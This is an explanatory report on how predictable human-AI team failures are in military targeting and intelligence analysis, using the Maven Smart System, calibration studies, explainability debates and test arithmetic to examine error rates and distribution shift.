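# Predictability of human-machine team failures in military and intelligence work, and the risks to rights, security and institutional reputation

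## How people and AI systems work together in military and intelligence settings

In human-machine teaming, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry out a task together, each relying on what the other produces. Armed forces use it to find targets and plan strikes, and intelligence agencies use it to sort through more images, intercepts and documents than their analysts could read in full. These teams can fail in ways that nobody predicted. For example, software may mislabel a building and a hurried analyst may accept the label, causing harm that neither error would have caused alone. Such failures affect the people whom the team misidentifies, the security of the state that relies on it and the reputation of the institution accountable for it. How predictable these failures are depends first on the kind of team and the work it does.

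### Team or tool

Official definitions of human-machine teams differ. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note for military planners, describes them as people, AI and robotics integrated into warfighting systems, with the emphasis on outperforming an opponent. Its example is a 2005 chess competition open to any mix of humans and computers. Two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and more powerful machines to win it, and the former world champion Garry Kasparov attributed this to their better process for working with the computers.

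Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report that the US military wants intelligent machines to be "trusted partners" to their operators as well as tools. They acknowledge that systems at the time were still largely tools, so they describe an ambition more than a practice.

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* is a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. It uses a definition from earlier research, in which a human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee uses interdependence to distinguish a team from a person using tools. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not teammates because they have no role of their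 own to coordinate with the soldier's. Several people who each report separately to one officer are not a team either. An AI system counts as a teammate only if it can work interdependently and with some degree of autonomy.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling software a "teammate". He argues that designers who promise one may mislead and disappoint users, and he prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the software serves a person who stays in control. Some of the research that the committee cites supports his point. One definition of "teammate-likeness" depends partly on how altruistic, benevolent and emotive an operator perceives the software to be, and no target-recognition program has those qualities. The committee answers that armed forces have long worked with animals, that team members need not have equal authority or responsibility,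 and that the metaphor helps designers see what a system still lacks. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes up the animal comparison and describes people as handlers of systems that will probably always be somewhat unpredictable and opaque.

The reply works for designers but less well for Shneiderman's users, who hear "teammate" and may trust a program as they would a colleague. It seems safest to define a human-machine team, or HMT-AI, without implying that the AI is a colleague, as people and one or more AI systems that work on the same task and depend on each other's output. The AI is often a decision-support system, which is software that gathers or ranks information or makes recommendations while a person formally decides. Konaev and colleagues include such software in the military's vision of teaming, alongside robots and virtual assistants, although its users may never see it at work.

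### What the machine does and where the person stands

In its simplest use, the software detects objects, such as a vehicle in drone video. It can also combine sources, so that a radar return and an intercepted signal appear at the same point on one map, then rank what it has found and recommend a response. Language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text, draft summaries and plans. Some systems also act in the physical world. Konaev and colleagues describe US Army interest in supply convoys where soldiers ride in the lead truck and driverless trucks follow. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that this arrangement would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk.

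Military writers describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person *in the loop* must approve an action before the system takes it. A person *on the loop* watches while the system acts and can stop it. When people are *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene. A crew is on the loop when it supervises Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, in automatic mode. The UK Ministry of Defence says it has no lethal autonomous weapons but accepts that Phalanx is "very highly automated". A system can operate with people out of the loop without using AI, and the Ministry points out that even a landmine can be called "autonomous" in loose military usage.

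As operators take on more machines, they move from controlling each one directly towards supervising them. In British trials in 2016, operators could cope with four or five uncrewed systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. An operator with more than that must let some run on their own. US policy allows this. A 2012 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, according to the National Academies, does not mean real-time control.

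A person can also be formally in the loop without really making the decision. The UK Ministry of Defence warned that if software filters information until one rational option remains, the operator has only "the illusion of a human made decision".

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which the data-analytics company Palantir builds for the US military, puts most of these functions on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Palantir's unpublished documentation and on interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project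 Maven*, so much of what outsiders know comes from people who built, bought or ran the system.

Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensor data, signals intelligence and location data. The version used by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts carried information between systems that could not exchange it, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

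Maven shows users a map with labelled objects and tools for acting on them. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes around potential targets, blue outlines for friendly forces and no-strike zones, and an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" that proposes which weapons to assign to each target.

The number of people using the Maven Smart System has grown very quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, and NATO allies and all the combatant commands now have it. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the figure at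 about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting among Maven's newer uses, so many people who now depend on its output work outside targeting cells.

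By the National Academies' test, the software that labels objects in video is closer to a team member than to a tool such as a map. It labels objects without anyone pointing them out, people need to validate its labels, and they depend on those labels because they cannot watch all the video themselves.

### From intelligence to an approved strike

In a strike run through Maven, computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, first search satellite and drone feeds and mark possible targets. A person then reviews each label and confirms or rejects it. CSIS calls this step "quick and straightforward", which is good software design but raises the question of how much the person checks. Next, the user selects a target, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks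 one, orders the strike from the same interface and watches the effects through the surveillance feeds.

AI detects possible targets, pairs targets with weapons and, since the arrival of language models, proposes courses of action. People validate its output, select from the options and order the strike. The law of armed conflict also requires them to apply distinction, which means attacking only military targets, and proportionality, which means weighing expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Maven's interface can show where civilians are, but the public demonstrations that CSIS summarises go from choosing the weapon to ordering the strike without showing who makes these two judgements or how long that person has to make them.

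Officials promote Maven for its speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the conference that Harper covered that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day. The head of the agency that ran Maven's image analysis has said that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, Tom's Hardware reports. At that rate, half an hour's recommendations would outnumber an average day's strikes, and a small staff would have to make many decisions about which ones to act on.

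These figures measure speed and headcount. CSIS holds that the gain does not reduce rigour or quality of judgement, but it gives no error rate for the detections, recommendations or strikes, so the claim is hard to assess.

### From collected data to a minister's desk

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle. It starts when a government department or minister needs to know something. The agencies collect material that may be relevant, and staff translate, transcribe and sort it. Analysts then assess what the material means, and a written assessment goes to the department or minister, whose next question starts the cycle again.

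AI is used most heavily at the processing stage because of the volume of data. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. When software selects which images people review, an object it misses may never reach an analyst. At the assessment stage, language models answer questions about a set of documents or look for patterns across thousands of detections. They also help with writing, and TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report that relays the BBC's, says that the technology in Maven helped prepare one-page reports for superiors. At the distribution stage, a Maven feature uses a language model to search the rules on what the United States may disclose to its allies.

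British officials face the same pressure. The foreword to a 2024 study of AI in intelligence assessment by CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, warns that without AI, analysts risk "drowning in data". It adds that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI systems as they do to older sources of insight. Those questions are harder to ask for people who see only the finished assessment. A commander using Maven can look at the picture behind the yellow box, but a minister reads a page or two of prose and cannot tell which parts came from a machine's summary unless the analyst has recorded it.

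### The language models inside Maven

For most of the time that Maven used language models, it ran on Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Through Palantir's software, users could question their data in ordinary language and build assistants for particular jobs. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no published test supports either number. The BBC, as relayed by TVN24, reported that analysts' imagery and other data passed to Claude and other large language models, which helped identify potential targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because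 a model with no connection to weapons can still influence which targets people choose.

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps said in March it would not use Claude in Maven. Others kept using Claude past the deadline, including for the war with Iran, and Kahn told the BBC that it was hard to remove because it was deeply integrated into Maven. For some months, people on the same platform were apparently working with different models or with none.

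By October, a spokesperson had told the trade publication MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The department has agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work, and Vincent (2026) reported early deployments of models tuned for military use in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Which of the three companies now supplies Maven is not public. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid speculates that it is OpenAI but cites no official confirmation (*Pentagono abbandona Claude*). All three companies have tools on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, but that portal is separate from Maven, so the tools there don't show which company supplies Maven.

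In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report for CETaS, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) analyse the human-machine team rather than the AI system alone, because they see predictability as depending on people and organisations as well as engineering. Predictability here means how far one can say at deployment what a system will do. They argue that even a system with no detectable fault can produce a formally correct result that nobody wanted or foresaw, and that the people working with it then decide whether to act on that result.

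## What it means to predict what a team will do

Taddeo and colleagues define predictability by whether one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" when the system goes into use. Engineers can often work out afterwards how software reached a result, but that doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it.

The definition covers correct results as well as errors. Suppose an intelligence agency sets its software to flag every phone that appears repeatedly near a militia's warehouse, and the software flags the phones of aid workers who hand out food next door. The software has done what the agency asked, so a search for software errors would find nothing wrong. But nobody expected aid workers on the list, and an analyst who assumes it contains militia members may pass it on as a list of suspects.

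### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two senses of predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as it did in tests or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions in the setting where they use it. The distinction was needed because the term was unclear. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable.

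Holland Michel's example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. Tests may have shown that it nearly always returns with a complete map, so its technical predictability is high. The soldiers who launch it still can't know what route it will take, because they don't know the layout of the tunnels. He holds that every autonomous system has some of this operational unpredictability, even if it never fails, because it has to deal with situations its operators cannot anticipate.

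The philosopher Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks this standard is too strict. By that standard, a soldier who enters the same tunnels is no more predictable than the drone, and neither is a simple program with exactly one output for each input, since nobody knows which inputs it will receive. Wood would instead ask whether people can predict what the system will do in a particular situation, such as whether the drone will turn back if it meets a locked door.

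Wood's question is a fairer test of the software, because it doesn't treat the shape of the tunnels as a failing of the drone. But to predict what will happen on a mission, a commander has to know both how the system responds to each situation and which situations it is likely to meet. A mistake about either can lead to a surprise. The question Taddeo and colleagues ask at deployment covers both.

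### Accuracy, reliability, explainability and trust

Debates about military AI often conflate predictability with other desirable properties. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that "transparency" can cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. A system can have one of these properties without another, so showing that it has one may do little to show that it has the others.

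A rangefinder that always reads 50 metres too long is inaccurate but perfectly predictable, so its user can subtract 50. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which defines predictability mathematically, recommends weighing it together with performance, because a system that always produces the worst possible result is as predictable as one that is always right. A system can also be accurate but unpredictable. If a program recognises 95 percent of vehicles correctly but its mistakes follow no known pattern, its users don't know which labels to check.

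Reliability is how rarely a system fails. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates it from predictability because failures can themselves be predictable. A radio that cuts out in every deep valley is unreliable, but a patrol can plan around it. A strong chess engine reliably beats human players, but they can't predict every move it makes, since a player who could would play as well as the engine. A claim about predictability therefore needs to specify what is being predicted, such as the winner or each move. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* focuses on measurable outcomes such as success or safety, on the view that predicting every step is often impractical and sometimes undesirable.

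Some engineers use "reliability" more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats predictability as one of its four parts, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds the ability to recover from failure and the ability to govern the system. A supplier who calls a product "reliable" in this sense may be promising much more than a low failure rate.

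A prediction has to be made before the event, while an explanation often comes afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that if a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which a good explanation doesn't settle. People can also predict things without being able to explain them, as most drivers do when they press the brake without understanding the hydraulics.

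Trustworthiness is broader still, because it concerns whether people should rely on a system for a given purpose. A landmine is highly predictable, since it explodes when someone steps on it, but nobody should trust it to tell a soldier from a child. An experienced scout may deserve trust even though her commanding officer cannot predict her route. The officer can still predict that she will stay within her orders, so the trust depends on some predictability.

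### The rate, the kind and the single failure

People who call a failure "unpredictable" may mean that they could not tell how often a system would fail, in what way, or whether it would fail in a particular case. A failure can be predictable in one of these ways but not another. With a fair die, for example, a six will come up about 100 times in 600 throws, and every throw will show a number from one to six, but nobody can predict the next throw.

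If image software is known to mislabel 2 percent of buildings, it will make about 20 mistakes in a set of 1,000, and usually between 11 and 29 if the mistakes are independent. A manager can use those numbers to decide how many analysts to assign to checking, but an analyst can't tell from them whether the software has mislabeled the building now on the screen.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses a biased coin, which lands heads 70 percent of the time, to show how little knowing the exact rate can reduce uncertainty about a single toss. Forecasts are measured by the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin and always gives heads a 50 percent chance scores 0.25. One who knows the exact bias scores 0.21 on average, which is the best possible without further information.

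AI failures usually follow more of a pattern than coin tosses do. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, A to F, that each have an average performance of 62.5 percent on roads that vary in fog and bends. Car A's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Forecasting failures well for cars C and D requires knowing both, while the failures of E and F fit no simple pattern. Someone who keeps car A off winding roads can get far better results than its average suggests, but someone using car E has little except the average to base a forecast on.

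The paper defines unpredictability as the average error of the best forecaster available. In its simplest form, the definition is:

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

Here *i* is the task, *s* the system and *u* the user. The forecaster p̂ gives a probability for each possible result *V*, *v* is the result that occurs, and *S* is a penalty for the difference between the forecast and *v*, such as the Brier score. *E* is the average over all cases, and *min* selects the forecaster with the lowest average penalty from those that a given amount of data and computing power allows. Predictability therefore depends partly on who is forecasting and what information they have. Car C, for example, looks erratic to someone who records only the fog. Because the formula includes the user, it can also describe a team, since the same software may give predictable results with one analyst but not with another.

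Knowing what kind of error a team may make helps people prepare for it, even if they cannot predict when it will occur. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* compares two errors. If tests show that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look for that error in battle. If an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for people, and no test has revealed this flaw, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until the shooting is over.

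UNIDIR (2021) describes failures of autonomous systems as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate, and calls them "known unknowns". One can predict that some failures will happen, but not when or where each will occur. Much is often known about the kinds of failure to expect, too. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) predicts that AI-enabled weapons will share the problems of self-driving cars, including hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty and planning failures. An army that fields such a weapon and then strikes a hallucinated target could truthfully say that it didn't foresee that particular strike, but not that nobody had foreseen failures of that kind.

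However, a broad enough description makes every failure foreseeable. The common knowledge that image software sometimes misidentifies things would not have helped the soldiers with the radiators. A kind of failure should count as predicted only if its description is specific enough for someone to act on, for instance by keeping the sensor away from heated buildings.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how well AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) predict their own failures. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 research tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, then rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

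They scored these ratings on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which tasks it failed. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

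These models' confidence estimates have thus become a better guide to how often the models fail than to which answers are wrong. The kind of failure was fairly stable. In customer service, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. These were civilian tasks with no human partner, so the scores can't be applied to a targeting cell. They do show that a supplier can honestly report better calibration even though an analyst is no better able to tell which output to reject.

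### When each member must anticipate the other

Surprising actions do more harm in a team than in a chess game, where an engine's opponent doesn't have to coordinate with it. In papers from 2004 and 2005, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, who study how people work with automation, made mutual predictability a condition of joint work, meaning that each member must be able to anticipate the others. This condition follows from the interdependence that the National Academies use to define a team, because people who rely on each other's output have to plan around it before they see it.

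In a convoy of driverless trucks behind a crewed one, for example, the lead driver may swerve around a crater. She needs to know beforehand whether the trucks behind her will follow her line, stop or drive into the crater. Their software also has to handle the way human drivers swerve. The software's part in this mutual predictability comes entirely from what its designers assumed or what it learned from data about people.

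Those assumptions can fail even when each is reasonable. The designers of an image-recognition program may set it to label objects even at low confidence, because they expect an analyst to check every label. The analyst may expect the program to label only objects it has identified with high confidence, and so check very few. The program then performs as it did in tests and the analyst works as she was trained to, but the team passes along doubtful labels that neither the designers nor the analyst would have approved.

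Predicting the team's error rate requires knowing both the software's error rate and how often the analyst catches its mistakes. If the software makes 20 mistakes and the analyst catches 80 percent of them, four get through. The catch rate has to be measured on mistakes the software actually makes. The analyst may misread the same blurred images that the software misreads, so a catch rate measured on clear images could make the team look safer than it is.

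People seem to value a partner that behaves as they expect. In an experiment in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), participants rated AI partners as more predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with when the partners kept closely to their behavioural settings. Letting participants choose those settings made the partners seem more effective and enjoyable but not significantly more predictable. These ratings measure how predictable the partners felt, and a user can feel sure of a system but still be wrong about what it will do next.

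### Whether an explanation makes a system predictable

Many people regard understanding a system and predicting it as nearly the same thing. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most brought up predictability without being prompted. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that users need a sufficient understanding of an autonomous weapon because without it "we will lose predictability".

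Wood disagrees, at least about the people who use such weapons in battle. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the weapon's decisions, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

Wood argues that when a person does supervise the weapon, explanations can mislead them. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image-recognition system produced heat maps showing which parts of a photograph mattered to its decision. The map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Marijan cites a similar worry that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first and gives users an "ersatz understanding". A fuller explanation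 might avoid this, but a soldier in combat has little time to read it. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it.

Wood's alternative is the relationship between a dog and its handler. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, and knows which one means that Buddy is sure there is food nearby and is trying to find it. He could describe this sniffing to a stranger as "faster and more frantic", but the stranger would not know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist may know much more about why dogs behave as they do and still predict this dog less well than its handler. A good handler also knows what kind of failure to expect, including when the dog is likely to misbehave.

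The example shows that people can predict what they cannot explain. Explanation still helps, because familiarity extends only to situations like those the handler has already seen, whereas an accurate explanation can also cover new ones. If the soldiers in the infrared example had known that their sensor identified people by patches of heat, they could have foreseen that it might mistake a radiator for a person without having seen it do so. *Self-CTRL* (2026) makes the same point with a language model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor rule, but anyone who knows it can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

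Researchers can test whether explanations help in this way by measuring simulatability. They ask a person or a second AI model to predict a system's output, with and without its explanation, and compare the results. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, which means predicting the output for the input being explained, from counterfactual simulation, which means using one case and its explanation to predict the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a soldier needs, because the next situation will rarely be identical to the last.

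The results give Wood a partial answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models' explanations of their own answers improved other models' predictions of their behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), earlier work found that a model's written reasoning helped prediction substantially more than statements of which parts of the input had mattered. Rudin's heat maps are a visual form of the less helpful type, so they may show explanations at their least useful.

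In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, though, the forecasters were AI models with time to read, and even in the best cases about two-thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a model acting as forecaster can predict without using the explanation, so its success need not mean that a person would learn anything from the same text. These findings do not address Wood's point about the pace of combat.

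Wood accepts that explanations help designers find and remove faults, but this concedes more than he acknowledges. If engineers find a fault they cannot remove, they can describe it to users before a mission, when there is time to read. His own remedy, that users get to know a system as a handler gets to know one dog over a long time, is also hard to apply to a platform such as Maven. The number of Maven users roughly doubled in eight months, and the Pentagon withdrew the language model that many of them had been using. An analyst who joined during those months had little chance to learn how the system tended to behave, and a short, accurate list of its likely errors would have helped her more than advice to get to know it.

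## Why the AI system's behaviour cannot be fully foreseen

A list of likely errors helps only with the errors on it, and Taddeo and colleagues argue that nobody can complete such a list for an AI system. Their technical argument has four steps:

1. Errors can enter an AI system while people design it, while they develop it and after they deploy it.
2. The possible sources of error are too many and too varied for anyone to account for all of them.
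3. Even a system in which nobody has found an error can produce results that are formally correct but unwanted.
4. So nobody can foresee, at the time of deployment, everything the system will do.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The error was introduced during development but caused trouble only when the program was used.

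An error that nobody listed may still have been foreseeable if nobody looked for it. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that those who could foresee it with enough time and resources currently have the least incentive to try. If so, more effort to foresee failures would prevent some of the surprises.

Effort cannot remove every limit, however. The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* describes a proof that, for some problems, a good neural network exists but no algorithm can produce it, however much data the algorithm has. Neural networks are the programs behind most current AI. The researchers add that AI can still be reliable in specific areas with specific methods, so the proof doesn't show that reliable target recognition is impossible. The second step is best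 read as a practical claim that an army or agency will miss something with the time, data and money it has.

An unwanted result often reveals a mistake in the design, because the designers asked for the wrong thing. Even if it always did, as one could object to the third step, tests would not find this kind of mistake. Testers compare the output with what the designers asked for, so a test of the software that flagged aid workers' phones near a militia's warehouse would have counted each phone as a success. The US National Intelligence University (2023) identifies people's claims to fully understand how AI works, rather than technical failure, as the greatest national security risk from AI.

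### When conditions differ from the training data

An image-recognition model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it pictures that people have labelled, and a procedure changes the numbers until the model's labels mostly match the human ones. The procedure reinforces any pattern that produces the right label. If every tank in the pictures has a turret and stands on sand, the model may depend on the turret, the sand or both, and developers can't tell which from its score.

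An AI system can perform poorly when the data in use differ from the data on which engineers built and tested it, a problem they call distribution shift. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms were good enough for use in Ukraine.

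Developers cannot tell from good development scores which models will work in deployment. causaLens' *Why machine learning “succeeds” in development but fails in deployment* describes Google research in which many models did equally well in training, but only some worked well in the real world. causaLens has an interest in this finding because it sells an alternative to conventional machine learning, but the tank example shows how such a difference could arise.

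Satellite images are especially hard to analyse. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth compared the task with checking faces at an airport passport gate. He was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image analysis. A traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view, while the object the NGA is looking for fills about 0.02 percent, and its owners are usually trying to hide it.

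Those owners also change their equipment. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the NGA, warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the new images they need for retraining, and approval procedures freeze a model in its approved form. She nevertheless considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. The two uses she considers proven are spotting changes across wide areas and following objects over time, for which it is often enough to know that something is a tank. Targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and she acknowledges that the labels for that are hard to obtain and keep current.

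Tests can also miss errors in the labels. If the people who label the training images mistake a type of long truck for a missile launcher, the model will learn to do the same. If they also label the test images, the model's mistake will count as a correct answer.

A model can recognise a building correctly while the building's record is years out of date. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to Military Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had taken the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. If the sources are right, better image recognition alone would not have corrected the record.

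### Maven's accuracy figures

The published figures for Maven's object recognition are old and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early claim that accuracy was about 80 percent a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, draws a less favourable account from Manson's book. Special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. Even after they found some uses for it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

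Both accounts could be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose software examines 10,000 patches of ground, of which 20 contain a vehicle, and classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly. It will find nearly all the vehicles but also flag about 100 empty patches, so about five out of six of its detections will be wrong.

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times, which relays the figures, gives no separate score for analysts in bad weather, so the size of Maven's disadvantage there is unclear.

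These numbers are now out of date, and more recent official statements report other measures. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that the models' time lag had improved by 80 percent in a year. He called the speed of inference (running a trained model on new images) the best measure of the year's progress. He also announced that the NGA had accredited two models under a new scheme for checking their quality, but gave no error rate for either. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven, and CSIS reports, also without an accuracy figure, that the platform has improved dramatically since 2024.

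Tom's Hardware reports a newer figure, attributing to CSIS a January 2026 finding that "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting was 25 percent under variable conditions. The wording does not make clear what the 25 percent is a share of. The article also quotes Whitworth as saying that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. Maven may well be much more accurate than it was in 2024, but outsiders cannot check this.

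### What a clean test can establish

Testing reduces uncertainty, and the mathematics shows by how much. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, testers commonly set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

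Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent, because a system that fails once in 100 uses would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. At that rate, 1,000 uses would produce ten failures on average. A very busy targeting operation could reach 1,000 uses in a day. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

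The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten video frames of the same truck are not ten separate tests, because software that recognises the truck in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. If 300 test images show only 30 vehicles, and the software gives the same result on every image of a vehicle, the test amounts to 30 trials and the ceiling is about 10 percent.

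Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Let *c* be the failure rate in clear weather, *s* the rate in snow and *w* the share of uses that take place in snow. The overall failure rate is then:

r = (1 − w) × c + w × s

If all 300 failure-free trials took place in clear weather, they limit *c*, the failure rate in clear weather, to about 1 percent but provide no evidence about *s*, the failure rate in snow. Suppose 40 percent of the system's uses are in snow, where it fails 30 percent of the time. With *c* at 1 percent, the overall rate is 12.6 percent, or 126 failures in 1,000 uses instead of the ten that a 1 percent rate would produce. The testers' arithmetic was correct, but their trials did not include the snow in which soldiers used the system.

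Testers can add trials in snow, fog and smoke, but they can only test conditions they think of. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes reliably predicting where a system will succeed and where it won't, a more modest goal than safety in every possible situation. The 2024 Maven figures could serve this purpose, because a commander who knows that recognition falls below 30 percent in bad weather can stop relying on it in those conditions.

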